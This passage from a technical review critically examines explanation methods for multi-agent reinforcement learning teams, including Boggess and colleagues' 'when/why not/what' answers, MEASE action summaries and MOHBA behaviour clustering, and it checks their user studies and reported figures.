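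The person who wrote the list also supplies part of a filtered answer. That person listed the need for a ground robot's help before the software examined any states, so an answer that includes this need can confirm that the team works together in this way, but the software did not discover the need.

The 116 people who compared charts with animations also tested these answers. Each person responded to six questions using filtered answers and six using unfiltered ones. They got an average of 5.2 questions right with the filter and 2.3 without it, and rated the filtered answers significantly higher on all seven measures, including satisfaction and trust. The statistical test has 1,390 degrees of freedom, two fewer than the 1,392 responses, so it again appears to treat responses from the same person as independent.

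A score of 2.3 out of six is about what guessing would produce if all the questions followed the pattern of the published samples, in which "when" and "why not" questions have two options and "what" questions have six. The unfiltered answers were therefore a weak baseline, because they often lacked the information about cooperation that participants needed.

### Unknown order and the word "may"

When agents act separately, their records may not show which of two tasks came first. The Hasse diagrams in the 2026 summaries have no chain of arrows between such tasks. To answer a "when" question, Boggess and colleagues find the task in question in each sampled episode's diagram and mark as uncertain every task not connected to it by a chain of arrows. The software treats uncertain tasks as completed when it builds the Boolean vectors, to avoid missing a possible requirement. The template then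 uses "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones.

In the rescue diagram, no chain of arrows connects the obstacle to the fire. If an operator asks when the flying robot fights the fire, the answer is that someone must rescue the victim first and that the team *may* also need to remove the obstacle first. Removing the obstacle is necessary, so "may" here does not mean that the task is optional.

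Some conditions marked "must" provide no information. In one example from the 2026 study, the question is when agents 2 and 4 complete task C. The first two conditions in the answer, that agent 2 must complete task C and that agent 4 must too, only repeat the question. The useful conditions are that task A must be complete and that task B may need to be.

"Why not" answers can also contain "may". If an operator asks why agents 2 and 4 have not completed task C when only task A is complete, the answer might be "Task B may need to be completed first."

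In the 2026 method, "what" questions concern the tasks that follow a given task. The software lists the tasks that come directly after it in the diagrams as certain, and those whose order relative to it is unknown as uncertain. After the rescue, for instance, the obstacle and fire tasks are both certain. After the obstacle is removed, the fire task is uncertain. If tasks A, B and C always occur in that order, the answer to "What comes after A?" includes B but not C, because only B directly follows A.

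The software combines these lists across episodes without counting how often each task appeared. A task that directly followed another in one episode out of 100 is therefore on the certain list, and may also be on the uncertain list. "Certain" here means that the order was clear in at least one episode, but an operator would probably take it to mean that the task always comes next.

### An answer with 153 uncertain conditions

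Boggess and colleagues compared their "when" answers with those from a method that applies Hayes and Shah's approach to each agent separately and combines the results. The combined answers treat every condition as certain. The table shows the number of conditions in the largest setting of each task, based on 100 episodes.

| Task | Agents | Tasks to complete | 2026 method: certain / uncertain | Combined answers: certain |
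|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 / 2 | 54 |
| Food collection | 9 | 9 | 13 / 11 | 104 |
| Door opening | 7 | 6 | 8 / 3 | 20 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 / 153 | 267 |

In the warehouse, the robots worked so independently that the answer had no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones. The uncertain conditions are stated with "may", which rules nothing out, so all of them may be correct. But the answer would not help an operator decide which delivery to bring forward. The combined answer has 267 conditions, but it is not necessarily more informative, because the combined method can include conditions unrelated to the task.

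Shortening the answer would not be enough, because a short answer can still leave an operator unsure what has to happen first. In a smaller warehouse with three robots, four tasks and independently trained policies, the "when" answer had only two conditions, but both were uncertain.

The warehouse answers were somewhat more informative for "what" questions, with nine certain tasks and 11 uncertain ones. That makes 20, but there are only 18 other tasks, which suggests that some are on both lists.

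Two changes could make the answers more useful. The first is to limit the question to a single robot, because each robot's record gives the full order of its tasks. An answer about what robot 3 does before delivering an item would then have no uncertain conditions, though it would not cover the other robots. The second is to give the robots a shared clock, which would settle the order of most tasks. Without a shared clock, the robots' separate records lack this information, so a better algorithm could not recover it.

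### The study of "may" answers

Twenty-one people with an average age of 24 took part in the study of the 2026 answers. Each answered four questions of each type, two with the new method and two with the combined single-agent answers, for a total of 12. The "when" questions used a map of a rescue mission with four robots and four tasks. For the "why not" questions, participants read why a task had failed on one map and then predicted whether it would succeed on another.

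Participants got significantly more answers right with the new method for all three question types (p ≤ 0.01 for each). The effect size, roughly the average gain divided by how much the gain varied between participants, was very large for each type, at 2.16 for "when", 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what". Ratings were also significantly higher on all seven measures, and the added uncertain conditions did not slow participants down.

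However, some questions required information that only the new method provided. One sample "why not" question offers "maybe" as an answer, but the combined answers contain no uncertain conditions that could lead a participant to choose it. A sample "what" question asks for every task that *could* come next, but the combined answers list only the certain ones. The study shows that people can understand a short answer that contains "may", but not whether they make better decisions with it or could use an answer with dozens of uncertain conditions.

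### Questions about a sequence of tasks

An operator may also have a whole plan in mind and want to know why the team does not follow it. In 2023, Boggess and colleagues published a method for answering such temporal questions, which concern the order of several tasks. It applies to teams with a joint policy. The operator first sees a plan the team can carry out and then proposes another, for example by asking why robot II does not first remove the obstacle with robot I and then fight the fire alone. The proposal can leave out some tasks, which the team may then do at any time.

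The software translates the proposed sequence of tasks τ₁, τ₂ and so on into a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events:

P>₀ [◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ ◇ …))]

The diamond means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The formula is true if the team has a probability above zero of eventually completing τ₁, then later τ₂, and so on. A model checker is a program that explores every path through a model to test whether a statement about it holds. The model checker PRISM searches the graph of abstract states for a path that fits the formula.

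If no path fits, the samples may have missed one that does, so the software runs the policy again. It starts from states that match the beginning of the proposed sequence as far as possible, prioritising those with fewer samples. In the experiments, it made ten runs of up to 50 steps each. If it still finds no suitable path, it treats the sequence as one the policy cannot produce. Boggess and colleagues say this is correct "with high probability" if there are enough runs and they are long enough, but they do not calculate the probability. Ten runs are likely to miss rare behaviour. If a sequence had a 1% chance of appearing in each run, ten independent runs would miss it about 90% of the time.

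A positive result also doesn't guarantee that the team can follow the plan, or that it often will. Boggess and colleagues argue that the policy can follow any path in the graph. But, as with the summaries, a path can combine parts of different episodes into a sequence that the team has never carried out, and perhaps cannot. Even if the team can follow the plan, it may do so only once in a thousand episodes, because the test requires only a probability above zero.

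When a sequence fails, the software explains the failure, repairs the failed part of the sequence and tests it again. To explain a failed task, it uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to produce a formula that distinguishes states in which the team completes the task from all other states. It then chooses the part of the formula closest to the operator's proposal. The table shows an example with three rescue robots.

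| Round | Sequence tested | What fails | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obstacle (I and II), victim (I), fire (II and III) | Obstacle | The robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle. |
| 2 | Fire (II and III), obstacle (I and II), victim (I) | Victim | Robot I needs robot III to help rescue the victim. |
| 3 | Fire (II and III), obstacle (I and II), victim (I and III) | Nothing | – |

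The operator receives both explanations. If the team did not complete a task in any sample, the software reports this and removes the task from the sequence. Boggess and colleagues call the explanations correct and complete, meaning that they identify the causes of every failure. Their proof shows that the process ends after a finite number of repairs, but not that each stated condition caused the failure.

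The word "must" in the first explanation is especially easy to misread. The samples come only from the trained policy, so they show only that the team always fought the fire before removing the obstacle. The fire may have made the obstacle impossible to reach, or the team may have learned this order even though the reverse was possible. An operator who can redirect the robots needs to know which is true, because the robots could remove the obstacle first only in the second case. The single-agent method that Boggess and colleagues used for comparison originally tested random actions in the environment, which can reveal what is physically possible. But this requires many samples, and they limited the method to the trained policy for their study.

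### Speed and results of temporal questions

The tests covered teams of two to nine agents and sequences of three to eight tasks. The table shows the largest setting for each task, where every infeasible sequence contained three failures.

| Task | Agents | Length of sequence | Abstract states | Feasible: time | Infeasible: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 445 | 24.4 s | 89.8 s |
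| Food collection | 5 | 5 | 152 | 4.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 8 | 1,089 | 21.7 s | 85.2 s |
| Door opening | 9 | 5 | 132 | 1.4 s | 126.8 s |

Infeasible sequences take longer because they require extra runs of the policy and an explanation for each failure. A two-minute wait would be acceptable when planning a mission but could be too long during one. The worst-case running time of model checking is doubly exponential in the length of the sequence (the exponent itself grows exponentially), so these times are a poor guide to much longer plans.

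In the user study, 88 people saw a plan that the robots could complete, a second plan that would fail and an explanation of why it would fail. They then judged whether a third plan was feasible, but did not ask questions of their own. On average, they answered 3.1 out of four questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with the adapted single-agent method (t(87) = −17.0, p ≤ 0.01).

The single-agent method explained only the first failure and could miss the need for cooperation. Two of the four plans in each part of the study had several failures, so participants sometimes lacked a fact they needed. Even so, an average of 0.6 correct answers out of four is surprisingly low, because choosing at random among the sample question's three options ("yes", "no" and "not sure") would give an average of 1.3. Participants may have chosen "not sure" often, or they may have assumed that fixing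 the first failure would make the plan work. The study had no group that received no explanation, so it cannot show whether a partial explanation is worse than none.

Boggess and colleagues report significantly higher ratings for understanding, satisfaction, detail and actionability, but the evidence is weaker than for the test scores. For understanding and detail, the reported test statistic (Z = −1.6) gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Ratings for completeness did not differ significantly, even though the single-agent explanations left out some failures. The researchers point out that participants did not know how many failures each plan contained, so they may have been unable to tell that an explanation was incomplete.

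## Choosing how much time and how many agents one statement covers

Boggess and colleagues' summaries and answers describe behaviour by task, so the tasks largely determine how much time and how many agents one statement covers. Some teams have no separate tasks. For instance, three agents carrying a platform together only make small movements until they arrive. MEASE, a 2026 method by Wai and colleagues, summarises such movements directly, using an adjustable time interval and agent threshold.

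The method developed over three years. *Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2023) summarised the actions of four tanks in the computer game StarCraft II. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to a longer tank mission and included human ratings of the results. The 2026 paper adds two tasks from a physics simulator and a test in which agents follow the summary as instructions. All the tests involved two to four agents.

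### A memory of episodes

MEASE takes the joint actions from 1,000 recorded episodes of each task and stores them in EM-ART 2, a neural network with two layers of categories. An event category holds one joint action and when it occurred. An episode category holds a whole sequence of events and its result, such as a win or a loss. People can read these categories directly, unlike the contents of the policy network.

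A setting called vigilance, between 0 and 1, determines how fine the categories are. The network compares each new record with the stored categories. The record joins a category if the match is at least as high as the vigilance, and otherwise starts a new one. For events, the match is

m = |x ∧ w| / |x|

where x is the new record and w the stored category, both written as lists of numbers. The symbol ∧ takes the smaller of each pair of numbers, and the bars add up the results. Suppose the lists contain a 1 for the action each of three agents chose and a 0 for every other action. Two joint actions that differ for one agent then have a match of 2/3. A vigilance of 0.6 would merge them and lose the difference before anyone had written a summary. Wai and colleagues set the vigilance for events to 1.0, so only identical events share a category.

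They set the vigilance for episodes much lower, at 0.25. The match here is the cosine similarity, which is 0 for episodes with no events in common and 1 for identical ones. If every event counted equally, two 100-step episodes would need only 25 events in common to share a category. The exact number varies because the network gives events graded values to preserve their order.

| Task | Agents | Step limit | Recorded joint actions | Event categories | Episode categories |
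|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Passage: pass through barriers | 2 | 100 | 100,000 | 3,405 | 149 |
| Balance: carry a ball on a platform | 3 | 100 | 99,964 | 3,883 | 59 |
| Short tank mission | 4 | 50 | 37,647 | 8,012 | 48 |
| Long tank mission | 4 | 300 | 44,500 | 17,608 | 58 |

In Balance, each episode category covers about 17 episodes on average. When an episode joins a category, the network adjusts the stored sequence towards it, so a category can blend several episodes into a sequence the team never performed. Wai and colleagues give one summary for Balance but do not report how many of the 1,000 episodes it represents.

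The figure of 44,500 joint actions for the long tank mission is puzzling. Over 1,000 episodes, it would mean an average of 44.5 steps per episode, but the one printed episode lasts 254 steps. Either the memory contains far fewer than 1,000 episodes or most of them ended early.

### Dividing an episode into intervals

The user sets the length of the intervals with an abstraction factor, φ. If L is the length of the longest episode, each interval lasts

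δ = L / φ

steps. Balance episodes last up to 100 steps, so a factor of 10 gives intervals of ten steps. A higher factor gives shorter intervals and a more detailed summary.

The software then averages the events in each interval. Each action is recorded as 1 or 0, so an agent's average for an action is the share of steps in which it took that action. An agent that moved up in five steps out of ten, up-right in three and up-left in two has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The 2023 paper prints one action per agent for each interval, presumably the one with the largest share, which is up in this example.

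The published formula also counts events outside the interval. It weights each event by how well its time matches the interval. If the episode lasts from 0 to 1, an event inside the interval has weight 1 − δ, and an event at a distance d outside it has weight 1 − δ − d, ignoring constants. With intervals of 0.1, an event inside has weight 0.9, and one that occurs 0.1 after the interval still has weight 0.8. Wai and colleagues describe the method as averaging only the events within the interval, so their software probably has a cut-off that the published algorithm omits. The calculations below use only events within the interval.

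### How many agents must agree

The threshold M is the number of agents that must share an action in an interval for the summary to mention that action. After applying the threshold, the software merges consecutive intervals with the same result into one line.

The 2023 paper shows one episode before and after this step, so readers can see what the threshold removes. The results match a threshold of two.

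| Steps | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 | Tank 4 | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | South | North | North | South | South, north |
| 19–21 | Attack enemy 1 | Attack enemy 3 | Attack enemy 1 | Attack enemy 1 | Attack enemy 1 |
| 22–24 | Attack enemy 1 | Attack enemy 1 | Attack enemy 2 | Attack enemy 1 | Attack enemy 1 |
| 28–30 | Attack enemy 2 | Attack enemy 2 | Attack enemy 2 | East | Attack enemy 2 |

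Tank 2 changed targets late and tank 3 changed early, but an operator who read only the last column would think that all four tanks were firing at the same enemy from step 19 to step 24. The operator would also not know that tank 4 drove off to the east near the end, or which two tanks went south at the start.

If each agent has one action per interval, a team of N agents with a threshold of M can have at most N / M actions in a line, rounded down. For three agents and a threshold of two, the limit is one action. Wai and colleagues state that they used a threshold of two, but nine of the ten intervals in their printed Balance summary contain two or three actions. A threshold of one would explain this.

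If no action reaches the threshold in an interval, the algorithm leaves that interval out and treats the intervals on either side as neighbours. For example, if the tanks drive west in one interval, all do different things in the next, and drive west again in the third, the algorithm merges the first and third intervals into a single line, "west", whose start and end times also cover the second. It stores the number of merged intervals, here two, which would reveal the gap, but the printed summaries omit this number.

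The algorithm also stores how many agents took each action, but the printed summaries omit it too. Including the number would add a few words, as in "attack enemy 2 (three of four tanks)", and the operator would know that one tank was doing something else.

### One trajectory at different settings

Wai and colleagues also print the first 20 steps of a Balance trajectory, in which three agents move a platform with a ball on it towards a target. The table shows how often each agent moved in each direction.

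| Steps | Agent | Up | Up-right | Up-left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1–10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1–10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 11–20 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

In steps 1 to 10, the most frequent actions of the three agents are up, up-left and up-left. With a threshold of two, the summary is "up-left". This leaves out agent 1, which moved up-left in only two of the ten steps. In steps 11 to 20, the most frequent actions are up, up and up-left, so the summary is "up" and leaves out agent 3 instead.

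The next table shows the summaries for other settings. In steps 6 to 10, agent 1 moved up and up-left equally often, and this tie is listed as up.

| Interval | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Up and up-left until step 15, then up | Up-left until step 15, then up | Up in steps 16–20 only |
| 10 steps | Up and up-left throughout | Up-left until step 10, then up | Nothing |
| 20 steps | Up and up-left | Up-left | Nothing |

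A supervisor who wants to know where the platform is heading, and can tolerate an error of a few steps in the time of the turn, could use the ten-step summary with a threshold of two. A summary with 20-step intervals leaves out the turn.

Someone who needs to know when the whole team pushes in the same direction, perhaps to keep people out of the way, would set the threshold to three and use short intervals. The five-step summary shows that the agents agreed in steps 16 to 20. The ten-step summary shows no agreement, because agent 3 moved up-left for most of the longer interval.

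An engineer trying to find out why the ball fell off would need a threshold of one, and the agents' names, which the summary leaves out. In this trajectory, agent 1 is the most likely place to start. It changed direction much more often than the others in the first ten steps, and those changes may have kept the platform level.

Balance also shows a limitation of counting agents that take the same action, because cooperation often requires different actions. If one robot holds a door while another drives through, a threshold of two agents removes both actions. Two robots that drive north for unrelated reasons would pass the threshold. The method also assumes that all agents have the same set of actions, so it would need changes to summarise a team of flying and ground robots.

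Finally, MEASE records when the agents acted, but not the circumstances. An operator who reads "up-left until step 10, then up" cannot tell whether the agents turned because of the target, the ball or each other. Wai and colleagues suggest adding information about the state in future work.

### Intervals that do not fit the stated factor

Wai and colleagues report an abstraction factor of 10 for all their tasks. The printed summaries are consistent with that factor for Balance, but not for the long tank mission.

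| Task | Step limit | Interval if φ = 10 | Printed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 100 | 10 steps | 10 steps |
| Short tank mission | 50 | 5 steps | 3 steps |
| Long tank mission | 300 | 30 steps | 4 steps |

The earlier papers explain the differences. The summary of the short mission is the same as the one from 2023, apart from the numbering of the enemies. That episode lasted 30 steps, so a factor of 10 gave intervals of three steps. The summary of the long mission likewise matches the one from 2024, for which Wai and colleagues reported a factor of 60. That episode lasted 254 steps, and 254 divided by 60 is about 4.2.

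The difference greatly affects what an operator would learn. The printed summary of the long mission has 26 lines. The tanks attack four enemies one after another in steps 57 to 76, and otherwise mostly drive from place to place. A summary with 30-step intervals would leave out the battle.

This follows from the printed lines if the tanks did what each line lists throughout its interval. Steps 31 to 60 include only four steps of the battle and at least 16 steps of driving north, so their summary would be "north". Steps 61 to 90 include the other 16 steps of the battle, but eight are against one enemy and four against each of two others. Two of the tanks also drive north for ten steps in this interval, and the other two do nothing for 14, so the summary would be "no operation, north".

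The summary omits the 16 steps of fighting but keeps the ten steps of driving because the software treats attacks on different enemies as different actions. If it had a single "attack" action, the battle would stay in the summary. The names of the actions therefore also affect the summary's granularity, although MEASE has no setting for them.

"No operation" appears in every line of the printed summary from step 77 on. In the original StarCraft challenge, only destroyed units take this action. If that is also true here, two tanks had been destroyed by step 77 and the other two finished the mission. Because the threshold was two, the summary could not have shown the loss of a single tank.

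### Running the explanation as a script

Wai and colleagues tested their explanation by having the tanks follow the lines of the summary at the stated times instead of choosing actions with the trained policy. The results appear to come from the short mission, whose summary contains the actions the researchers changed. In that summary, the tanks drive west, spread out to the north and south, drive west again, advance to the east, and then attack the four enemies one after another. The test consisted of ten runs of 1,000 episodes each.

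| What the tanks followed | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Trained policy | 93.7% |
| Explanation | 93.2% |
| Explanation with "south, north" changed to "west, north" at step 4 | 88.1% |
| Explanation with "west" changed to "north, west" at step 8 | 69.9% |
| Explanation without spreading out | 19.8% |

The explanation won almost as often as the policy. The abstract describes this as 93% of the policy's performance, but 93.2 is 99.5% of 93.7. Wai and colleagues conclude that the explanation faithfully represents the coordination the policy learned. They also take the results of the altered versions as evidence that MEASE identifies the actions that matter.

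The test shows that this sequence of actions is enough to win the short mission. It is much weaker evidence about how the trained tanks decide what to do, because the researchers describe the mission as low in randomness. If a game always starts and responds in the same way, a player could win by repeating a fixed script without observing the game.

There is good evidence that this happens in StarCraft. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could observe only the time step and their own identity number, and tested them on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used set of 14 scenarios. In several scenarios, these agents won as often as agents that could see their allies and enemies. They failed to learn a good policy in only four of the 14. Ellis and colleagues did not test the tank missions, but their results show that a script's success in a predictable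 scenario is not surprising.

One team of tanks might fire at whichever enemy is closest, while another always fires at enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in that order. If the enemy always approaches in the same way, both teams may behave identically and win equally often. An operator would want to know which team they had, because only the first could cope with an enemy that came from the other side.

The number of event categories in the memory suggests that the trained tanks did not always repeat the same sequence of actions. Each category holds one joint action at one time step, so a team that repeated a single sequence would produce at most 50 categories in the short, 50-step mission. The tanks produced 8,012. The explanation may therefore describe one of many ways the team wins.

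It is unclear how predictable the tested mission was. *Benchmarking MARL on Long Horizon Sequential Multi-Objective Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2024) describes short tank missions in which the tanks win by reaching a randomly placed target. The printed explanation contains no movement after step 12, so a script based on it probably could not find such a target. The tested version probably had a fixed target or counted defeating the enemy as a win.

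The script that the tanks followed must also have contained more than the printed explanation. "South, north" does not specify which two of the four tanks go south, and there are six possible pairs. The software also needed a rule for a tank whose assigned enemy was already destroyed or out of range. The 93.2% win rate is for this fuller script, which the operator does not see.

Similarly, the altered versions show only that the script depends on spreading out, since its win rate falls by more than 73 percentage points without it. The trained policy might depend on it less, because tanks that observe one another could react if one ended up in the wrong place.

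A more informative test would use Balance or Joint Passage, where the objects start in random places. Wai and colleagues describe both tasks as highly random but report no such test for either. A script of "up-left, then up" would carry the ball in the same direction wherever the target was, so it would probably fail in most episodes. The explanation could still accurately describe the episode it came from, because running it as a script tests only whether it works as a plan for new conditions.

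### Ratings from 31 people

Wai and colleagues also showed their explanations to 31 people with varying experience of strategy games. Each participant watched ten episodes, five from each tank mission, first without and then with an explanation. They rated six statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Median rating | Short mission | Long mission |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.9 | 4.0 |
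| Usefulness | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction | 3.8 | 3.8 |

These ratings are favourable, and the longer mission did not lower them. However, the study did not ask participants to predict what the tanks would do next or to answer questions with right and wrong answers, as the studies by Boggess and colleagues did. It therefore provides no direct evidence that participants understood the tanks better.

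One statement was that the explanation contained accurate information. Participants could compare the explanation with the video but could not judge whether it matched the policy. Another was that the explanation helped them understand the actions in the video. They always saw the explanation on the second viewing, and watching the same episode twice may help by itself. The study also did not test another type of explanation or vary the interval or threshold, so it cannot show which settings people find easiest to use.

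The 2024 study had a similar design and reported overall agreement of 86.67% for a short mission and 83.33% for the long one, which correspond to 26 and 25 out of 30. Participants answered six questions about each of five games, so the figures may be the share of the 30 question-game pairs that received sufficiently high ratings. If so, the two missions differed by one pair.

A prediction study could use the same videos. The researchers could stop an episode at step 18, show participants the summary so far and ask them to predict tank 2's next target. Comparing answers at different thresholds would show how much less accurate participants' predictions become when the summary leaves out individual tanks.

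### When one agent's brief action matters

An action appears in a MEASE summary only if it is the agent's most frequent action in the interval and at least M agents share it. Suppose one robot brakes for three steps and otherwise drives forward. If M is 1, the braking disappears from any interval longer than six steps. If M is 2, it disappears from every interval unless another robot brakes too. An operator who wants to see it has to shorten the interval and lower M, and will then also see many unimportant actions. With one-step intervals and M set to 1, the summary of a 100-step Balance episode would be the full log of 300 actions.

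How often an action occurs is a poor guide to how much it matters. In the short tank mission, spreading out takes three of the 30 steps. With ten-step intervals, the summary of steps 1 to 10 would be "west", because each tank drives west for six of them. That summary would omit spreading out, even though removing it reduced the script's win rate to 19.8%.

The threshold is harder to choose for larger teams. If 200 robots have nine possible actions, at least two robots will usually take almost every action, so a threshold of two removes very little. A threshold of 100 would produce a short summary, but 99 robots could drive the wrong way without appearing in it. Wai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method could scale to any number of agents. That may be true of the computation, but there is no evidence yet about which thresholds would be useful for teams of more than four agents.

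One remedy is to exempt certain events from both filters, so that a collision, an emergency stop or the loss of an agent always appears, even if it involves one agent for one step. This works only for events that someone thought of in advance, and few people would have listed "spreading out".

In missions that a script can win, running the explanation as a script could also help the researchers choose the settings. They could make the summary gradually coarser, run each version in the simulator and stop when the win rate falls. The 2024 paper mentions an analysis of which abstraction factors worked best for each mission, but does not give its results.

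The operator can also change the abstraction factor and the threshold from one summary to the next, because the software applies them only when it produces a summary, but changing the vigilance requires rebuilding the memory. An operator could start with ten lines for the whole episode and ask for a finer summary of any line that looked wrong. The risk is that a coarse line such as "west" does not look wrong, so the operator would have no reason to ask for more detail.

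## Finding groups and behaviour patterns that nobody has named in advance

Boggess and colleagues' summaries and answers need a list of predicates or tasks, and MEASE needs thresholds that someone sets by hand. A list cannot include a pattern that nobody has noticed. Clustering methods instead use the trajectories to sort similar behaviour into unnamed groups. A person then looks at examples from each group and names it.

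### One code for the team and one for each agent

Reward alone does not identify such groups. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained 50 teams on a simple task in which three agents start at the centre of an area with three hills and each receives a reward for climbing any of them. Two of the teams earned similar total rewards, but agents 0 and 2 behaved differently in one team than in the other.

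MOHBA compresses each trajectory into codes, which are lists of four or eight numbers. A joint code z describes what the team did, and a local code zᵢ describes what agent i did. The method needs the recorded states and actions of all the agents, but not their rewards or policy networks.

Encoder networks read a whole trajectory τ and estimate its codes. Another network predicts the local codes from the joint code. Finally, a reconstructed policy predicts each agent's action at every step from the current state and the agent's local code. Training adjusts all these networks to maximise

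J = E[Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s, zᵢ)] − β { E[Σ KL(q(zᵢ | τ) ‖ p(zᵢ | z))] + KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z)) }

averaged over the trajectories. E is an average over sampled codes. The first sum covers all agents and steps, and is highest when the reconstructed policies give high probability to the actions the agents really took. KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are the same. The first KL term penalises local codes that the joint code does not predict, which links the two levels. The second keeps the joint codes close to a mixture of eight bell-shaped distributions, which encourages them to form clusters. The number β sets the weight of both penalties.

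Under this objective, the codes only need to contain information that the reconstructed policies cannot get from the state, so they mainly record how episodes differ. If the robots cut the same dangerous corner in every episode, the reconstructed policies could learn this habit without using the codes, and the operator would not see it in the clusters.

### What the clusters contained

In a second task, two agents earned a reward if both entered region A, or if one entered A and the other B. They earned nothing if both entered B. Each agent had two clusters of local codes, one per region, so four combinations were possible. MOHBA found three main clusters of joint codes, which matched the three rewarded combinations. An operator could therefore see what each agent does and which combinations occur.

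Omidshafiei and colleagues also tested a version with only a joint code. In the hill task, its error in predicting actions was 6.9, compared with 1.3 for the full method, but its clusters were about equally tight (0.18 and 0.17). The local codes helped describe individual agents but did not tighten the team's clusters.

The researchers then used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, for tasks that divide one body among several agents. In HalfCheetah, one agent controls the back leg of a running figure and the other controls the front leg. In one cluster the figure ran with its body arched up, and in another with its body arched down. The two clusters' codes were close together for the back leg but far apart for the front leg. Videos confirmed that the front leg accounted for the difference in posture.

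In AntWalker, four agents each control one leg. One cluster had a medium reward, and its videos showed one leg walking fairly well while the other three stayed still. From the reward alone, an operator could have seen that the team was mediocre, but not that three of the agents were doing nothing. The software only separated these trajectories from the others, and a person had to watch the videos to find out what they had in common.

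### Changes during training

Omidshafiei and colleagues saved trajectories at regular intervals during training to track how the codes changed. In one run of the two-region task, the joint code settled in one cluster, while in another it kept switching between two. The local codes showed that agent 0 had settled on one region while agent 1 kept changing. An engineer could use this to decide which agent's training to examine first.

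Omidshafiei and colleagues also applied MOHBA to hide-and-seek, a simulated game in which two hiders and two seekers can move boxes and ramps. OpenAI had published policies from several stages of training. The researchers recorded 100 episodes from each of four stages, which OpenAI's experts had labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They then mixed the 400 episodes and trained MOHBA on them without the labels. The resulting clusters matched the experts' labels well, for the team and for individual agents.

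This is the method's best check against human names, but each label describes a stage of training, so every episode from that stage gets the same label whether or not the agents used a ramp in it. The four policies may also differ in ways unrelated to forts or ramps, such as how fast the agents turn, and any of these differences could separate the clusters. Labelling each episode from its video would be a better test.

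The other datasets have a similar problem, because they combine 30 to 50 separate training runs and include early, unskilled behaviour. In HalfCheetah, about 93% of the trajectories earned less than half the highest reward. The results show that MOHBA can tell differently trained teams apart. An operator usually supervises one trained team and wants to know how its behaviour varies from day to day, and those differences are probably smaller. The experiments also covered only two to four agents.

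MOHBA gives each episode one joint code, even if the team changes strategy halfway through. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works on a finer timescale, but for only one agent. It connects parts of trajectories in a graph according to how often one follows another and how close they are in space, then divides the graph into clusters. The agent's cluster can change with any action. A version for teams could show an operator when the team's strategy changed.

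### Treating several agents as one

Another way to shorten a description is to replace many agents with a few collective ones. *Summarizing Societies* (Memarian, Touzel and colleagues, 2022) calls this agent abstraction and adapts a method for merging bisimilar states. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. An agent can treat such states as one without losing any information that affects its rewards.

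Exact matches are rare, so researchers also use a bisimulation metric, a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and grows as they become less alike. A common form is

d(s, t) = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) }

Here R is the reward for taking action a, P is the distribution of next states, and γ reduces the weight of later differences. W is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Since W depends on d, the software starts with all distances at zero and recalculates them until they stop changing. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes these final distances as the fixed point of an operator.

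Memarian and colleagues apply the idea to the other agents' joint actions, as one learning agent experiences them. They analyse a version they call crude, based on which joint actions the agent has experienced. If the others use only a few of their possible joint actions, the agent has less to learn. They show that this lowers the guaranteed limit on how much reward the agent can lose, and they use the size of the improvement, a compression factor, as a sign that a group acts as one.

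For example, two robots that can each either hold a door or drive through it have four possible joint actions. If one always holds the door while the other drives through, and they sometimes swap roles, only two of the four occur. This low number shows that the robots are coordinating, even though they never take the same action at the same time.

Memarian and colleagues tested their factor on a large set of human games of Diplomacy, a board game in which each player commands several armies and fleets. Each unit belongs to a player, so the correct groups are known. The factor correlated strongly with the degree to which units belonged to the same players. According to the conference listing of the paper, under Riemer, Touzel and colleagues, it also revealed moments of stronger central control during a game. People controlled the units in these games, so the results do not show that the factor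 finds groups among trained agents.

A short record can also make independent agents look coordinated. However a large team of robots behaves, a record of 200 steps can contain at most 200 different joint actions, a tiny share of those possible. One remedy could be to shuffle the order of each robot's actions separately and count the joint actions again. If the robots are coordinated, the real record should contain fewer different joint actions than the shuffled ones.

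*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a more demanding test: a group counts as one agent if viewing its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does, even if its members behave differently. In actor-critic learning, a common training method, one component (the actor) adjusts its actions to increase the reward that a second component (the critic) predicts, while the critic adjusts its predictions to reduce their error. Neither component maximises the actual reward directly, but the pair can behave as one agent that does. The test excludes goals that every behaviour satisfies equally, because they would make anything an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to actor-critic learning and voting rules, and discuss multi-agent reinforcement learning as a possible application.

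### Six robots, two groups

This invented example shows what a grouping can hide. Six delivery robots share a building, and the table gives the probability that each robot stops in each of three situations.

| Robot | Corridor clear | Another robot ahead | Person ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
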